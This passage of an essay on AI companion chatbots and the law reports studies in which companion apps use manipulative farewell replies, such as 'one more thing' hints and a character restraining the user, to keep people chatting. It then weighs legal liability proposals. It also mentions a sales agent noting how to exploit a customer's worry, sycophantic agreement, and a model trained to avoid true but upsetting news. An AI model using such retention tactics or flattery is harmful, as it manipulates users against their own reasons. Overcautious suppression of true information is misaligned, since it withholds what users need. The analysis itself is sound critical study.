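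The division between developer and operator also leaves out users, who have created millions of characters on Character.ai. On Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers talked to popular characters that appeared on the screen. A possessive character who grabs the user's arm might be there because someone wrote it as melodrama and other people enjoyed it. The company may have written none of the lines, but it decides which characters to display and whether a story continues after the user says goodbye.

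Flourish, the app with no such replies, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It was also the only one of the six without paid extras. Its result shows that companion apps don't have to try to keep users from leaving, but we can't tell which of its differences from the others was responsible. The incentive to keep people online can't be the whole explanation, since Chai carries advertisements and had the lowest rate of the other five.

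De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. After a 15-minute conversation with a chatbot, 1,161 participants said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did. The most effective was the chatbot's remark that it had one more thing to say before they went. Participants who read it stayed for 98 seconds on average and sent 3.6 more messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.2 messages after a neutral farewell. Curiosity, but not enjoyment, helped explain why they stayed. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the same remark worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

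When a user is about to leave a chat, "one more thing" can introduce a good reason to stay, for instance that their train is cancelled. In a companion app, the remark is careless because it would appear whether or not the chatbot had anything to add. Testers could check this by varying whether the chatbot has any news and seeing whether the remark still appears.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to give up such an app. Ratings averaged 74 out of 100 when the chatbot physically restrained the user, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The hint about one more thing scored 43, no worse than neutral, although participants recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that watched only usage and cancellations would therefore have good commercial grounds to remove the restraint and keep the hint, and it might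 believe that it had dealt with manipulation.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose applying to AI two methods that the law already uses to judge conduct without knowing what anyone had in mind. One is to ascribe intention, by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The other is to apply an objective standard of conduct, as negligence law does.

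Ayres and Balkin compare the program to an agent acting for a principal, as an employee acts for an employer. The defendants would be the people who design, train, deploy or host the program, not the program itself, and they would have to take reasonable care to reduce the risks it creates. This would hold even where the law requires proof that a human being acted knowingly or recklessly. Ayres and Balkin argue that such requirements exist mainly to protect human freedom, because people who fear punishment for an innocent mistake may keep quiet. A program doesn't need that protection, since it has no freedom to lose and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

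A developer worried about lawsuits could train its model to avoid anything upsetting, including true news of a car seat recall. Ayres and Balkin argue that listeners' interests wouldn't justify asking about a program's state of mind. That may be right, but it leaves open how strict the objective standard should be.

They apply the proposal to defamation and copyright. If a model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they would treat the model as a defectively designed product rather than a reckless journalist, and a warning to users wouldn't excuse a poor design. One company may have trained the model, another fine-tuned it and a third offered it to the public, and each would owe the care appropriate to its role. That care could include choosing training material carefully, testing for known risks, filtering output and updating the system as problems appear.

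Ayres and Balkin identify people who owe users some care, which Baron's account didn't do when applied to chatbots. Their division of duties also suits cases like the debt charity's, where the developer should answer for a tendency that the charity couldn't have known about.

The proposal doesn't define what those people should avoid, whereas the law already defines defamation. "Take reasonable care not to manipulate users" requires different things depending on whether manipulation is trickery or indifference to reasons. A company using the first definition would look for false beliefs and might keep the hint about one more thing.

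Ayres and Balkin also hold that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. This principle protects people most when the human would have owed them a high duty of care. A chatbot that does a financial adviser's work would have to meet the adviser's standard, which is the highest the law imposes. But a shop assistant who makes a parent feel guilty about an old car seat seldom breaks any law, so the principle gives customers little protection from a chatbot that does the same.

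American product law offers a more promising route, because a design can be defective if its risks outweigh its usefulness. The availability of a safer alternative is also relevant, and Flourish is some evidence that a companion can let people leave. Evidence of harm also changes what is foreseeable. A company that had never examined its chatbot's farewells could perhaps have pleaded ignorance before De Freitas and colleagues published their figures, but one that has read them and changes nothing is closer to recklessness than to negligence.

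In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) question the premise that the law should treat AI as lacking intentions. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents kept pursuing goals and developed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They apply these factors to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider, without suggesting that the chatbot should become a legal person. Their approach might suit the sales agent that wrote itself notes on how to use a customer's worry, but it is less useful when a model has merely picked up a habit of agreeing with people.

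An objective standard and the indifference view can also lead to different judgements of the same company. Suppose the car-seat shop starts testing whether customers understand its chatbot's messages, and drops those that explain nothing, only because its lawyers insist. It has taken reasonable care, and its customers now get reasons. By the demanding version of Klenk's test, the shop is still indifferent, because it would go back to using guilt if the lawyers allowed it. A court has little reason to be concerned about that indifference as long as the lawyers keep insisting.
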